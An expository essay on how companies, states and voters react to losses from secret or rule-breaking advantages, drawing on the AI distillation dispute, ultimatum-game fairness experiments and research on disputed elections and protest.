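# How rivals and governments respond when a competitor gains advantage through non-transparent means

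## What counts as an advantage gained by non-transparent means

A non-transparent advantage is a gain whose size, source or method rivals cannot check at the time. The rivals may be companies, political parties or states. Researchers on law, psychology, elections and war have studied how the losing side responds, mostly without reference to one another's work. Their findings bear on whether such a loss provokes more anger, and more dangerous reactions, than an equal loss under rules that everyone had accepted. This question became pressing in artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026, as companies and governments competed over systems whose development they largely kept private.

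Suppose a laboratory builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It tests a rival's new release, finds that the rival has overtaken it, and starts to lose customers. The rival could have got ahead in different ways, each causing the same loss.

If the rival published its method a year ago and then carried it out better than anyone else, the laboratory has no grounds for complaint. It can read the paper, estimate the gap and try to close it. If the rival worked in secret but broke no rule, the laboratory still has no grounds for complaint, but it can no longer tell how large the gap is. The released model may be the rival's best, or the rival may be holding back a stronger one. The laboratory will probably speed up its own work, and it may draw an adverse inference, which means treating the rival's silence as evidence for the worse possibility.

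Suppose instead that the rival opens thousands of accounts under false names, puts millions of questions to the laboratory's model and trains on the answers, which the contract for those accounts forbids. The laboratory can now accuse the rival of breaking a contract, and it will close the accounts, call its lawyers and perhaps go to the government. In the last case, both companies have agreed to limit the computing power used in any one training run, and the rival secretly exceeds the limit. The laboratory then loses both its lead and the agreement, and has reason to doubt the rival's other promises.

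### Broken rules and hidden methods

Rule-breaking means violating a rule the parties had accepted, such as one in a treaty, law, contract or contest. Lawful secrecy means withholding information that no rule requires a party to reveal. An opaque procedure is one that those affected by its result cannot inspect, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

American trade-secret law protects a firm's secrets but punishes only some ways of obtaining them. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A competitor uses "improper means" if it obtains the secret through theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or the breach of a duty of secrecy. Improper means do not include arriving at the same idea independently or reverse engineering, which is taking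 a product apart to learn how it works.

Much of the secrecy in AI is lawful. Outsiders learn what a developer's unreleased models can do only after a delay, if at all. Helen Toner heads a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that the leading companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their own work. She also said that companies choose whether and when to share news of how fast AI is advancing. A rival that judges a company by its products may therefore miss its latest work.

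Whether someone broke a rule and whether others can see what happened are separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

| | Rivals can see how the gain came about | Rivals cannot see how the gain came about |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule broken** | A basketball player fouls an opponent in front of the referee to stop an easy basket, and accepts the penalty | A runner takes a banned drug and conceals it |
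| **No rule broken** | A laboratory publishes a better training method and wins customers with it | A drinks company keeps its recipe in a safe |

The sporting examples show that people object to more than concealment. *Competition and fair play*, a Human Kinetics text on the ethics of sport, follows the philosopher Nicholas Dixon in reserving "cheating" for deceitful rule-breaking. It classes the strategic foul, where the advantage exceeds the penalty, as gamesmanship. But it still holds that a team that wins by open fouling has not shown that it is the better team.

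The loser usually cannot tell the table's two right-hand cells apart. A vote count behind locked doors may be perfectly honest, but it looks the same to the losing party if it is not. The loser has to guess which row the case belongs in, and most disputes in this field are about that guess.

### Conduct that no agreed rule covers

The table assumes that the parties know what the rule is. In AI they often do not, and the clearest example is distillation.

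Distillation is training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the "teacher"). The developer puts many questions to the teacher and uses the answers as training data. Companies routinely distill their own models. Toner notes that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures. The post also calls distillation in general "a widely used and legitimate training method".

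If Anthropic is right about the facts, the easiest rule to point to is its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to train competing systems without permission. The company also does not sell access in China. But Anthropic alone wrote those terms. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economic analysis of the practice, says that the major developers have all declared distillation a breach of their terms since Anthropic's accusation. That makes the prohibition an industry position among the companies with the most to lose from copying, but it does not show that the accused or their government accepted the rule.

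Lawyers disagree about whether distillation, apart from any breach of contract, is also theft of a trade secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that it probably is not. The distiller never breaks in to take the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs, so it is hard to say that the developer was keeping them secret. He concedes that the best opposing argument is that thousands of coordinated accounts might reveal more about a model than any normal customer could learn. Toner thinks that, to the extent that distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, it could amount to acquiring trade secrets by improper means. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context*, gives another reason to doubt the comparison with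 reverse engineering. Someone who dismantles a purchased machine studies what the maker chose to sell, whereas the distiller goes after learned patterns that the developer deliberately did not release.

The dispute depends on whether there was a trade secret to take. The false names look like misrepresentation, which the statute lists as improper, but under the same statute, obtaining something by improper means is misappropriation only if it is a secret. Sokhansanj therefore focuses on the accounts, arguing that using fake credentials to evade a ban may violate the federal computer-fraud law even where the copying itself violates only the terms of service.

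Practice does not settle the matter either. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk, in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, admitted under questioning that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some degree, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes Chinese officials defending distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. One of its sources said Chinese developers had also asked their own regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection of its output begins.

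In such a case the two sides put the same conduct in different cells of the table. The accuser considers it hidden rule-breaking, while the accused considers it an ordinary method that nobody had validly forbidden, and may come to regard the punishment as the real breach.

### Resentment and fear

Competitors who lose out to a non-transparent gain may react strongly because they resent how the rival made it, or because they fear what they cannot see. Resentment and fear usually occur together, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

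Resentment becomes a grievance when the loser believes the loss was wrongful and wants it reversed or punished. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how a grievance develops in steps. A person notices an injury (naming), decides that somebody is at fault (blaming), and then asks the person or organization blamed for a remedy (claiming). A refusal turns the claim into a dispute. One of the paper's examples is asbestosis among shipyard workers, who for years took it for granted that installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They had a grievance only once they saw the condition as an injury and held an employer or a manufacturer responsible.

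An advantage that stays hidden causes no grievance, because the loser never gets as far as naming the injury, so exposure matters as much as the act. Felstiner and colleagues define a grievance from the injured person's point of view, so a real one can arise even where no agreed rule exists. The loser need only believe that the rival violated a norm and that something could be done about it.

A state may attack a rival out of fear, even if it isn't angry and the rival has done nothing wrong. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied when a state will start a war to stop a rival from growing stronger. They show that if everyone can see a military investment as it happens, peace holds, because the threat of attack deters the rival from making the investment. If the rival can arm unseen, it may be tempted to do so before its adversary can stop it. The adversary knows this, and may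 strike even without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming. This is preventive action, which means moving against a rival now because of its feared future strength, rather than because it is about to attack.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If grievance drives the response, the response should depend on the method even when the gain is the same. A three-month lead won through fake accounts should provoke more anger and more effort to punish than a three-month lead won through published research, even when the loser is certain how long both leads are. Compensation or an admission of fault should soften the response more than proof that the gain was small.

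If fear drives the response, the response should vary with the size and uncertainty of the gain, even when the method is the same. Suppose two rivals keep equally lawful secrets, but one is known to be about three months ahead, while the other could be anywhere from level to two years ahead. The second should provoke a more drastic reaction. An apology wouldn't reduce the fear, because the rival has nothing to apologize for. Letting someone inspect the rival's work might reduce it greatly, but could increase it if the inspection confirmed a two-year lead.

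Experiments on fairness can hold a loss fixed and vary only how it came about, but this is seldom possible in real rivalries. People who break rules tend to hide it, so rule-breaking also tends to leave the loser less certain about what the rival has gained. The method is also evidence about the gain, because a rival that secretly broke an agreed limit has shown that it will hide things. Even a loser who doesn't care about the rule itself may reasonably become more afraid.

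A laboratory that is sure its rival copied has grounds to be angrier but less frightened than one facing an independent discovery. Toner stresses that distillation speeds up or replaces some stages of development and cannot take a whole model. Gains from copying may also stop when the rival loses access to the source. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Zhipu who said that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model. But a laboratory will rarely be sure that its rival copied. Moonshot, for instance, has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and outsiders cannot easily check.

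The parties' statements are a poor guide to their motives. A complaint of theft wins more sympathy than an admission of fear, so a frightened government has good reason to talk about theft. Anthropic's post makes both appeals, describing a violation of its terms and warning that foreign governments could use the extracted capabilities for military purposes.

### The range of responses

A loser can answer in many ways. From mild to severe, the main ones are these:

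- Protest, in public or in private. In July 2026 US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, according to The Straits Times, and got no concrete commitment.
- Matching the conduct. The loser starts doing what the rival did, and whatever norm there was gets weaker. Musk's testimony shows that distillation is common among American companies, though not that xAI took it up in retaliation.
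- Withdrawal of access, as when a developer closes suspicious accounts or stops selling to a whole country.
- A lawsuit, which requires a defendant within reach of a court and a law that covers the conduct.
- Sanction, meaning a penalty that a government imposes on a named offender. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the US government to identify, punish and deter hostile distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that the bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026.
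- Sabotage: secret damage to the rival's equipment, data or software.
- Force, up to and including war.

The order is rough. Losing access to a supplier can hurt a company more than losing a lawsuit.

Export controls fall between withdrawal of access and sanction. These government rules require a license to send goods or technology abroad, and the United States uses them to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips. But a company can use chips in another country by renting computing power from a data center there. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that extends the controls to some data centers abroad if they rent out a lot of advanced computing power to firms based in China. Some operators already doing so must obtain permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings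 Institution told VOA that defenses against distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model for particular tasks. Limits on computing power affect pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

Controls of this kind restrict every company of a given nationality, including those that never copied anything. That fits fear of a rival's growth better than a grievance, which would single out the offender. Sanctions can do that, but they depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out a hidden act and with what confidence. A lawsuit requires attribution that will stand up in court. Closing an account requires only a suspicious pattern of use, and matching the conduct requires no accusation. More severe responses probably require more proof when the motive is punishment, but fear can reverse this.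 In Debs and Monteiro's argument, the state that goes to war does so because it cannot get proof in time.

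## How people judge a loss when they suspect cheating

Economists have measured resentment mostly with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

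In practice proposers are much more generous. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) gathered results from several countries. In nearly all of them, most proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum, and almost none offered less than 20%. They had good reason to be generous, because responders often refused low offers even though refusing cost them money.

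### The same offer with different alternatives

A refusal could mean that the responder dislikes ending up with less or resents what the proposer did. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher separated these motives by limiting the proposer to two possible offers. One was always 8/2, with eight units for the proposer and two for the responder, and the other varied. About 44% of responders refused the 8/2 split when the alternative was 5/5, but only about 9% refused it when the alternative was 10/0.

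In each case, the responder can accept two units and leave the proposer with eight, or refuse and leave both with nothing. But the proposer looks greedy for choosing this split over 5/5, while choosing it over 10/0 is the kinder option.

Fehr and Schmidt's own model shows why dislike of inequality cannot explain this. It describes a person who receives x while the other player receives y:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

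U is the person's satisfaction with the result, α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β measures how much the person minds being ahead. The model assumes that β is at least zero, less than one and no larger than α, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. It sets no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to take $1.25 away from a richer player.

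For a responder who accepts the 8/2 split, x is 2 and y is 8, so U = 2 − 6α. Refusing gives U = 0, so the responder refuses if α is greater than one third. This calculation doesn't include the offer that the proposer turned down, so the model predicts the same rejection rate whether the alternative was 5/5 or 10/0. The 35-point gap between the two measured rates is the responders' reaction to the proposer's choice itself.

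Falk and colleagues concluded that models based only on payoffs cannot fully account for this kind of retaliation. Fehr and Schmidt had already accepted that intentions matter. They left intentions out of their model to keep the mathematics manageable, because an earlier model that includes them, by the economist Matthew Rabin, works only for two-player games.

Players in these games are usually strangers who meet once, and the responder knows exactly how large the loss is, so the responder has little reason to fear the proposer's future strength or suspect a hidden loss. The gap is therefore good evidence that people can resent a method without being afraid. But the proposer made the unkind choice openly and within the rules, so the games do not show how much concealment or rule-breaking would add to that resentment.

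Some responders will give up their own share purely to hurt a greedy proposer. In a related experiment, the proposer again chose between 5/5 and 8/2, and 56% of responders refused the 8/2 split under the normal rules, where a refusal left both players with nothing. In a second version, a refusal took two units from each player. This left the responder with nothing and the proposer with six, so the gap between them stayed the same, but 19% still refused. About a third of the refusals under the normal rules may therefore not have been attempts to narrow the gap. The 56% figure is only approximate, because Falk and colleagues got 44% with the same pair of offers.

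It also matters whether the proposer knew the offer was unfair. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had players divide 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal splits much more often when they knew the proposer was aware of the different values. In disputes such as the one over distillation, the accused may say that nobody had told them of any rule. If the accuser believes them, the same loss should cause less anger.

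Researchers are more certain that intentions matter than about how much they matter. *Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) tested the two best-established models of how people repay kind and unkind treatment. In twelve small ultimatum games with nearly 500 online participants, people's behavior departed from both models.

### Losses that nobody chose

In an experiment by Sally Blount (1995), some responders received an offer from the other player, some from a random computer draw, and some from a third person with no stake in the result. Responders were willing to accept significantly less from the computer than from the other player, but there was no such drop with the third person. This counts against the view that people punish greed, since the third person had nothing to gain.

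Blount's design may explain the odd result. In two of her three conditions, participants made decisions in both roles before learning which one they would have. In one condition there were no real proposers, because the experimenters made the offers themselves. Later experiments avoided these problems and found a clearer effect. In one by Theo Offerman, participants were 67% more likely to reduce another player's payoff when that player had chosen to hurt them than when a computer had made the choice.

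In another game, one player could give the other up to six units or take up to six away. The second player could then pay to retaliate, and each unit spent destroyed three of the first player's. For every amount taken, victims spent more on retaliation when the other player had chosen to take it than when a random device had made the decision. They still retaliated somewhat after the random device, even though the other player had done nothing, so the loss alone produced some hostility.

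Intention seems to matter less when people respond to kindness than when they respond to harm. Most experiments find that people repay a favor almost as generously when it happened by chance as when someone chose to do it, although a few find a clear effect of intention. If the same is true between rivals, a company may lose more goodwill by being caught secretly gaining one advantage than it earns by volunteering information it could have kept private.

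### Suspicion without proof

In all these games the injured player knows what happened. In a variant called the Yes-No game, the responder must accept or refuse an offer without seeing it. *Will you accept without knowing what* compares this to signing a work contract that states the salary but leaves out working hours and pension. The responder cannot refuse only low offers, so the proposer has no reason to think that a low offer is riskier than a generous one. The responder can still refuse, but that punishes a fair proposer as much as an unfair one.

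*Too Lucky to Be True* (2025), by Bortolotti, Soraperra and colleagues, comes closer to the case of a rival whose success may or may not be honest. Online workers in the United States made five choices between a safe payment and a gamble with equal odds of paying 800 tokens or nothing. The safe payment ranged from 100 to 500 tokens.

The experiment had three versions, which differed in how the gamble was settled:

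- A computer drew the result, so nobody could cheat.
- The players tossed a coin in private and reported the result. The instructions asked for honesty, but nobody could check.
- The players again reported their own toss, but each was paired with a passive bystander. If the player claimed a win, the bystander got nothing, and if the player admitted a loss, the bystander got 800 tokens.

The researchers then asked 237 students at the University of Cologne to act as spectators. Each looked at pairs of players and could move money from one to the other. The spectators received a fixed fee, so their decisions didn't affect their own pay. They could see who had gambled and who had won, but they couldn't tell whether a winner had been lucky or had lied.

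From each spectator's twenty decisions, the researchers estimated how many held each of three views:

| Spectator's rule for unequal pairs | Computer draw | Self-reported toss | Self-reported toss with a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never redistribute | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| Equalize only if both players gambled | 41% | 24% | 15% |
| Always equalize | 12% | 36% | 45% |

When cheating was impossible, most spectators either left the money alone or evened out winnings only between two players who had both gambled, giving a player who had taken the safe payment no share of a gambler's winnings. When cheating was possible, many spectators instead split the money equally whatever the players had chosen. The differences between the computer draw and the other two versions are unlikely to be due to chance. The further shift when a bystander stood to lose is of borderline statistical significance.

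The pattern also fits suspicion better than a general preference for equality. A gambler who reported a loss gave no reason for suspicion, because a loss paid nothing. When such a gambler was paired with a player who had taken the safe payment, redistribution did not rise significantly. It rose when the gambler claimed to have won, although the statistical evidence for this is weak in the version without a bystander.

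Bortolotti and colleagues did not assign all the sessions at random, which could have put different kinds of students in different versions of the experiment. They repeated the analysis using only the randomized sessions, which covered the computer draw and the plain self-report, and got similar results.

Spectators who split the money equally within every pair penalized many honest winners along with the liars. In the plain self-report version, gamblers claimed to have won 72% of the time, when a fair coin would give 50%. If nobody hid a win, about seven in ten of the claimed wins were true. Government controls on every company of one nationality also penalize the honest ones.

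Spectators who always equalized and those who never redistributed had similar beliefs about how common cheating was. The researchers paid for accurate guesses about how many gamblers would claim a win. The average guesses, 74% without a bystander and 70% with one, were close to the truth.

Better statistics therefore won't always produce agreement. Two governments could accept that a fifth of an industry's gains come from copying, yet one may want to penalize the whole industry and the other to leave it alone. Proof of whether a particular winner cheated might lead them to agree, but the experiment never gave its spectators such proof. In a separate experiment on the same question, left-wing spectators reduced inequality substantially when cheating was possible, while right-wing spectators did not significantly change their choices. Differences in belief again did not explain the split. Bortolotti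 and colleagues found no significant effect of political views, but only 13% of their participants described themselves as right-wing.

The spectators had no stake, so they judged as onlookers, much as an ally or a regulator would, and not out of fear for themselves. Someone who had lost money to a suspiciously lucky winner might react more strongly and consider the odds less carefully.

People who feel cheated may also start cheating. Houser, Vetter and Winter (2012) had participants play a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. Participants then tossed a coin in private and could earn more by lying about the result. Those who had received little or nothing, and those who said the other player had treated them unfairly, were more likely to cheat. Since lying about the coin toss did nothing to punish the stingy player, unfair treatment seems to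 weaken people's respect for rules more generally. A company that believes its competitors are copying may therefore become less scrupulous even toward those that never copied from it.

### How much the procedure matters to the loser

Psychologists use the term procedural fairness for how fair people find the process behind a result, as distinct from the result itself. In a review that became a standard reference, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found that procedural fairness matters most when the outcome is bad. Employees passed over for a promotion are more likely than those who get it to ask how the committee decided, and learning that the process was fair makes them less bitter.

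Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, doubt that governments and companies can make losses much easier to bear by improving their procedures. Earlier researchers often measured how fair people felt a procedure was and found that those who felt it was fairer were more likely to accept the decision. But an authority can choose only the procedure, not how people will feel about it.

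The researchers reported 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, participants read about a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and said which decision they preferred. They then learned the decision and whether politicians, expert officials or voters in a referendum had made it. In nine experiments the decision was real. The researchers gave school classes about $290 on average to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Each class discussed the choice, then decided by a procedure that the researchers had picked at random. In one of these experiments, the researchers intervened on behalf of the side that had just lost and made some classes vote again.

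Esaiasson and colleagues trace how procedure and outcome affect people's acceptance of a decision. To increase acceptance, a better procedure has to make people feel that the process was fair, and that feeling has to make them more willing to accept the decision. The procedure's total effect is the product of these two effects. Getting the preferred outcome raises acceptance directly and also makes people think better of the procedure.

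Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better procedure raises perceived fairness by two points on a ten-point scale, and that each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.3 points. The better procedure then raises acceptance by 0.6 points. If winning also raises perceived fairness by two points, it adds the same 0.6 points. If winning also raises acceptance directly by three points, its total effect is 3.6 points, six times that of the better procedure.

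In the actual experiments, too, participants valued fair procedures, but getting the outcome they wanted influenced whether they accepted the decision far more. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, ran two survey experiments on the general population and also found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Researchers find a similar gap between winners and losers after elections.

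This is consistent with Brockner and Wiesenfeld, because winning or losing can have a larger effect than the fairness of the procedure, even if losers care about the procedure more than winners do. A comparison between equal losses, one open and one hidden, involves only losers, so the large effect of winning does not influence the result.

The Swedish experiments also covered a fairly narrow range of procedures. A referendum, a council vote and a decision by experts are all legitimate ways to settle a local question. The forced second vote comes closer to cheating, but few of the experiments resembled theft or fraud. The small effect of choosing one legitimate procedure over another is therefore weak evidence of how people respond when someone breaks the rules.

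The experiments do show that losing makes people think worse of the procedure. Even a sincere company will be more suspicious of its rival's methods when it has fallen behind than when it is ahead, so its complaint is weak evidence of what the rival did.

*Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) reports two experiments on how people react when someone from another group has authority over them. People's expectations of bias played a key part in whether they accepted the authority's decision and whether they intended to protest. Rival states usually expect bias from each other, so a procedure that would satisfy a neutral observer may not satisfy them.

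People may also accept a decision but lose respect for whoever made it. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support* adapts the Swedish design to study this, measuring support for political authorities instead of acceptance of a single decision. Support may be the better measure for rivalries, where the loser often has to accept the loss and what matters is how it behaves afterward.

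### Whether openness makes a loss easier to accept

If hidden methods cause suspicion, showing people how a decision was made should help. The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues tested this with fictional accounts of decisions in schools. Openness made people more willing to accept the procedure, but decision-makers could do about as well by deciding behind closed doors and carefully explaining their reasons afterward as by opening the meeting itself. A fully open process did better only when the discussion people saw came close to an ideal exchange of arguments.

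De Fine Licht found that openness did less for an authority's legitimacy when officials had to weigh human life against money. People who watch such a decision see trade-offs they would rather not think about. In *Theorizing the Role of Justifications in Creating Public Acceptance of Hard Decisions*, de Fine Licht and Esaiasson start from the same difficulty, that elected leaders often have to make controversial decisions and still need most citizens to accept or at least tolerate them.

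An explanation after the fact works for a school because parents and pupils know the people involved and can find out later whether the promised changes happened. A rival laboratory that hears "we found a better training method" has much less reason to believe it, since a cheat would offer the same explanation as an honest developer. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well an unsupported explanation works between competitors. They also tested openness about how a group had reached a decision, which did not reveal the kind of capability that a competitor could copy or an adversary might fear.

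### When firms and states are the losers

Most of these experiments involve students or online workers and modest sums of money. But Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in Indonesia in which players divided the equivalent of three months' income. The usual pattern of offers and refusals held, though rejections fell slightly at the highest stakes. Even three months' income is very little compared with a company's survival or a country's security.

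The amount of damage a punisher can do for each unit given up probably matters more. A responder who refuses an 8/2 split gives up two units to destroy eight, a ratio of four to one. A government that imposes sanctions, or a company that cuts off a large customer, often does much less damage relative to its own loss. In experiments where each member of a group could contribute to a shared fund or not, players could pay to punish those who gave nothing. When each unit spent destroyed three, 36% of all players contributed and then punished those who hadn't. When each unit destroyed only one, 25% still did so. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that nobody would punish at that ratio, because doing so leaves the gap between the two players unchanged.

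Markets can prevent fair-minded people from acting on their resentment. When several sellers compete for one buyer who insists on a very low price, a seller who finds the price unfair can refuse, but the buyer will still get that price from a less scrupulous seller. Fehr and Schmidt show that in this situation a single selfish player can lead many strongly fair-minded ones to behave selfishly too. In the shared-fund experiments, about three quarters of players contributed nothing by the last round when they couldn't punish each other. When players could punish individuals who didn't contribute, average contributions stayed at around 75% of what players had.

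How companies react to a suspected cheat may therefore depend on whether they can retaliate against that particular competitor. A laboratory that sells access to its model through accounts can close the suspicious ones. If a laboratory instead loses customers to the secret method of a competitor it has no dealings with, it has no similar option, and its managers may just work harder, however angry they are.

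Companies and states are also made up of many people, which can slow an impulsive reaction. A chief executive may be furious, but lawyers, directors and investors will ask what retaliation would achieve. It can also push leaders to retaliate, since they answer to people with strong feelings about fairness. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that customers object to prices they consider unfair, and that firms avoid cutting wages in a recession because they fear damaging morale. A government whose voters believe another country has robbed them may come under similar pressure, which researchers have studied with survey experiments on foreign policy.

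Finally, an ultimatum game ends when the players collect their money, so a responder who refuses two units need not fear what the proposer will do later. Companies and states have to consider whether a rival will return with a much stronger product or an army. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of a government's response comes from resentment when fear is also present.

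## When disputed election results lead to unrest

The losers of an election, who have to live under the winner for years, may resent how the winner gained power and fear how the winner will use it. Most accept the result anyway, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *Losers' consent* (2005), Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug argue that the ability to accept defeat is a central requirement of democracy. Winners have little reason to overturn a system that has just put them in power, so its survival depends largely on the losers.

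### How far winners and losers differ

Losers can accept an election result and still think worse of the system that produced it. Anderson and his co-authors used surveys from 1999 and 2000 to compare 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. *Losers' Consent*, a project summary from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, reports that losers showed less support than winners on every measure, including belief in the core principles of democracy. It suggests that defeat does more damage in new democracies, where losers have not yet learned to accept defeat. Voters for the formerly dominant Communist parties supported the democratic system less than other voters did, but they had at least as much confidence in parliament, perhaps because their parties could keep pursuing their aims there.

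The gap in satisfaction with democracy between voters on the winning and losing sides of elections has grown since the 1990s. Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, combined about 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024 on how satisfied people were with the way democracy works in their country. After allowing for country, age, gender and education, winners were 5.5 points more satisfied than losers on a 100-point scale at the start of the period, and 10.3 points more by the end. Winners' satisfaction stayed roughly level on average, while losers' satisfaction fell until it was close to that of people who had not voted.

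Dawson tested two explanations for the growth in the gap. Weaker democratic institutions give the losing side less protection from the winner, so defeat has worse consequences, while greater polarization, or hostility between political camps, might make the same defeat more painful. Declining institutions accounted for about 27% of the growth, but the estimate for polarization was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The institutional explanation involves fear of what the winner might do next as much as resentment. However, other changes in the same countries could have caused both the institutional decline and the growing gap.

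People can be unhappy with democracy without thinking an election was stolen, but American surveys have asked about the elections themselves. In November 2024, 84% of voters for the losing candidate, Kamala Harris, told Pew Research Center (2024) that elections across the country had been run well, compared with 93% of Donald Trump's voters. After Trump lost in 2020, Pew found that only 21% of his supporters said the same. Among Democrats, 94% did that year, according to Good Faith Media's *Republican Voters Confidence In Election Integrity Soars Between 2020 and 2024* (2024). The gap between the winning and losing sides therefore fell from about 73 points in 2020 to 9 points in 2024.

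Losing an election lowers trust in elections among the loser's supporters. Morning Consult's *Trust in elections increased in 2024 especially among Republicans* reports that trust fell 18 points among Democrats after 2024 and 32 points among Republicans after 2020. But Harris conceded, while Trump claimed the election had been stolen from him, and defeat alone does not seem to produce a collapse like the one in 2020.

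### How a stolen election brings protesters together

Dissatisfied losers mostly stay at home. Suppose a million people in a capital city want a corrupt government gone. Each of them faces the corruption separately, paying a bribe to a traffic policeman one month and to a hospital clerk the next. Anyone who protests alone will probably go to jail and change nothing. So they all keep paying bribes, and the government stays in office even though nearly everyone would be better off without it. Political scientists call this a collective action problem.

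A rigged election wrongs many people at once. Each of them knows this, so they can expect others to protest too, and a larger crowd makes protest safer. If the police can arrest 500 people in a night, each person in a crowd of 1,000 has a one-in-two chance of arrest, compared with one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000. Protesters also have more to gain than they would from protesting a single bribe, because overturning the result would remove the government. And they have a deadline, because they need to act before the supposed winner takes office.

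The argument explains why crowds form after a stolen election when they did not form before, but not why any particular person joins them, since each person could stay home and let others take the risk.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) presents a more formal version of this argument, using models in which a ruler decides whether to hold elections and citizens decide whether to rebel. Citizens see different evidence of how well the ruler is governing, so they find it hard to agree on when to rebel. An election calendar and known rules give them a common signal, because everybody notices when the ruler cancels a vote or blatantly rigs one. A ruler who expects such a move to trigger a revolt has a reason to hold honest elections and to leave after losing.

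Rule-breaking can therefore be more destabilizing than lawful secrecy, even if people resent the two equally. Where no rule exists, opponents lack a shared signal to act at the same time. Fraud can provide that signal only if people detect it.

Crowds overturned governments after disputed elections in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. In Ukraine, a bodyguard had released secret recordings in 2000 in which President Leonid Kuchma allegedly arranged kickbacks and plotted against opponents. Over the next three years, opposition groups never brought more than about 50,000 people onto the streets of Kyiv, but hundreds of thousands came after the rigged presidential runoff of November 2004. The crimes alleged from the recordings were at least as serious as vote-rigging, so their seriousness does not explain the difference in turnout.

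Coordination is a better explanation, but other factors also contributed. The Ukrainian opposition had spent four years organizing and had watched protesters win in Serbia and Georgia. In all four countries, the security forces also refrained from armed attacks on the crowds. Protesters in Belarus tried and failed to overturn an election result in March 2006.

The size of a protest is a poor measure of how much people resent the cheating itself. Many of the protesters in the square in Kyiv had been angry with their government for years, and the election gave them an occasion to act on that anger.

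### What happens when observers expose the fraud

If fraud has to become public before people can act on it, exposing it may set off unrest. Daxecker (2012), in *The cost of exposing cheating*, tested this with 189 election rounds in Africa between 1997 and 2009. She recorded whether a reputable international mission, such as one from the Carter Center or the European Union, had observed each round, and found that 37% had been observed. She looked for evidence of serious fraud in the US State Department's human rights reports and counted violent events, including riots and attacks on civilians, in the three months after each vote.

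Her statistical model predicted 4.4 violent events after an election with neither serious fraud nor reputable observers, and 23.4 after an election with both. Part of that fivefold difference comes from the fraud itself, so the effect of publicity is smaller than the full difference. But fraud and observers together were associated with more violence than their separate effects would predict, which is evidence that publicity adds to the violence.

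In Ethiopia's 2005 parliamentary election, for example, European Union observers reported irregularities in the vote count at half of the polling stations they visited. Opposition parties cited these findings in their complaints to the electoral board. The board, which the government had appointed, ordered new votes in only 39 of more than 299 disputed constituencies. Someone also leaked a critical internal report by the observers to the press. Protests followed, and government forces committed most of the violence. Daxecker's count includes such repression, so a high number does not necessarily mean that the losers attacked anyone.

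Observers may, however, choose to go where they expect trouble. If so, they would be present at violent elections without having made them worse. To account for this, Daxecker compared observed and unobserved elections matched on earlier election violence, earlier fraud, political stability, income, level of democracy, and whether the country was voting again after a suspension of elections. She found the same result in the 135 elections that remained after matching.

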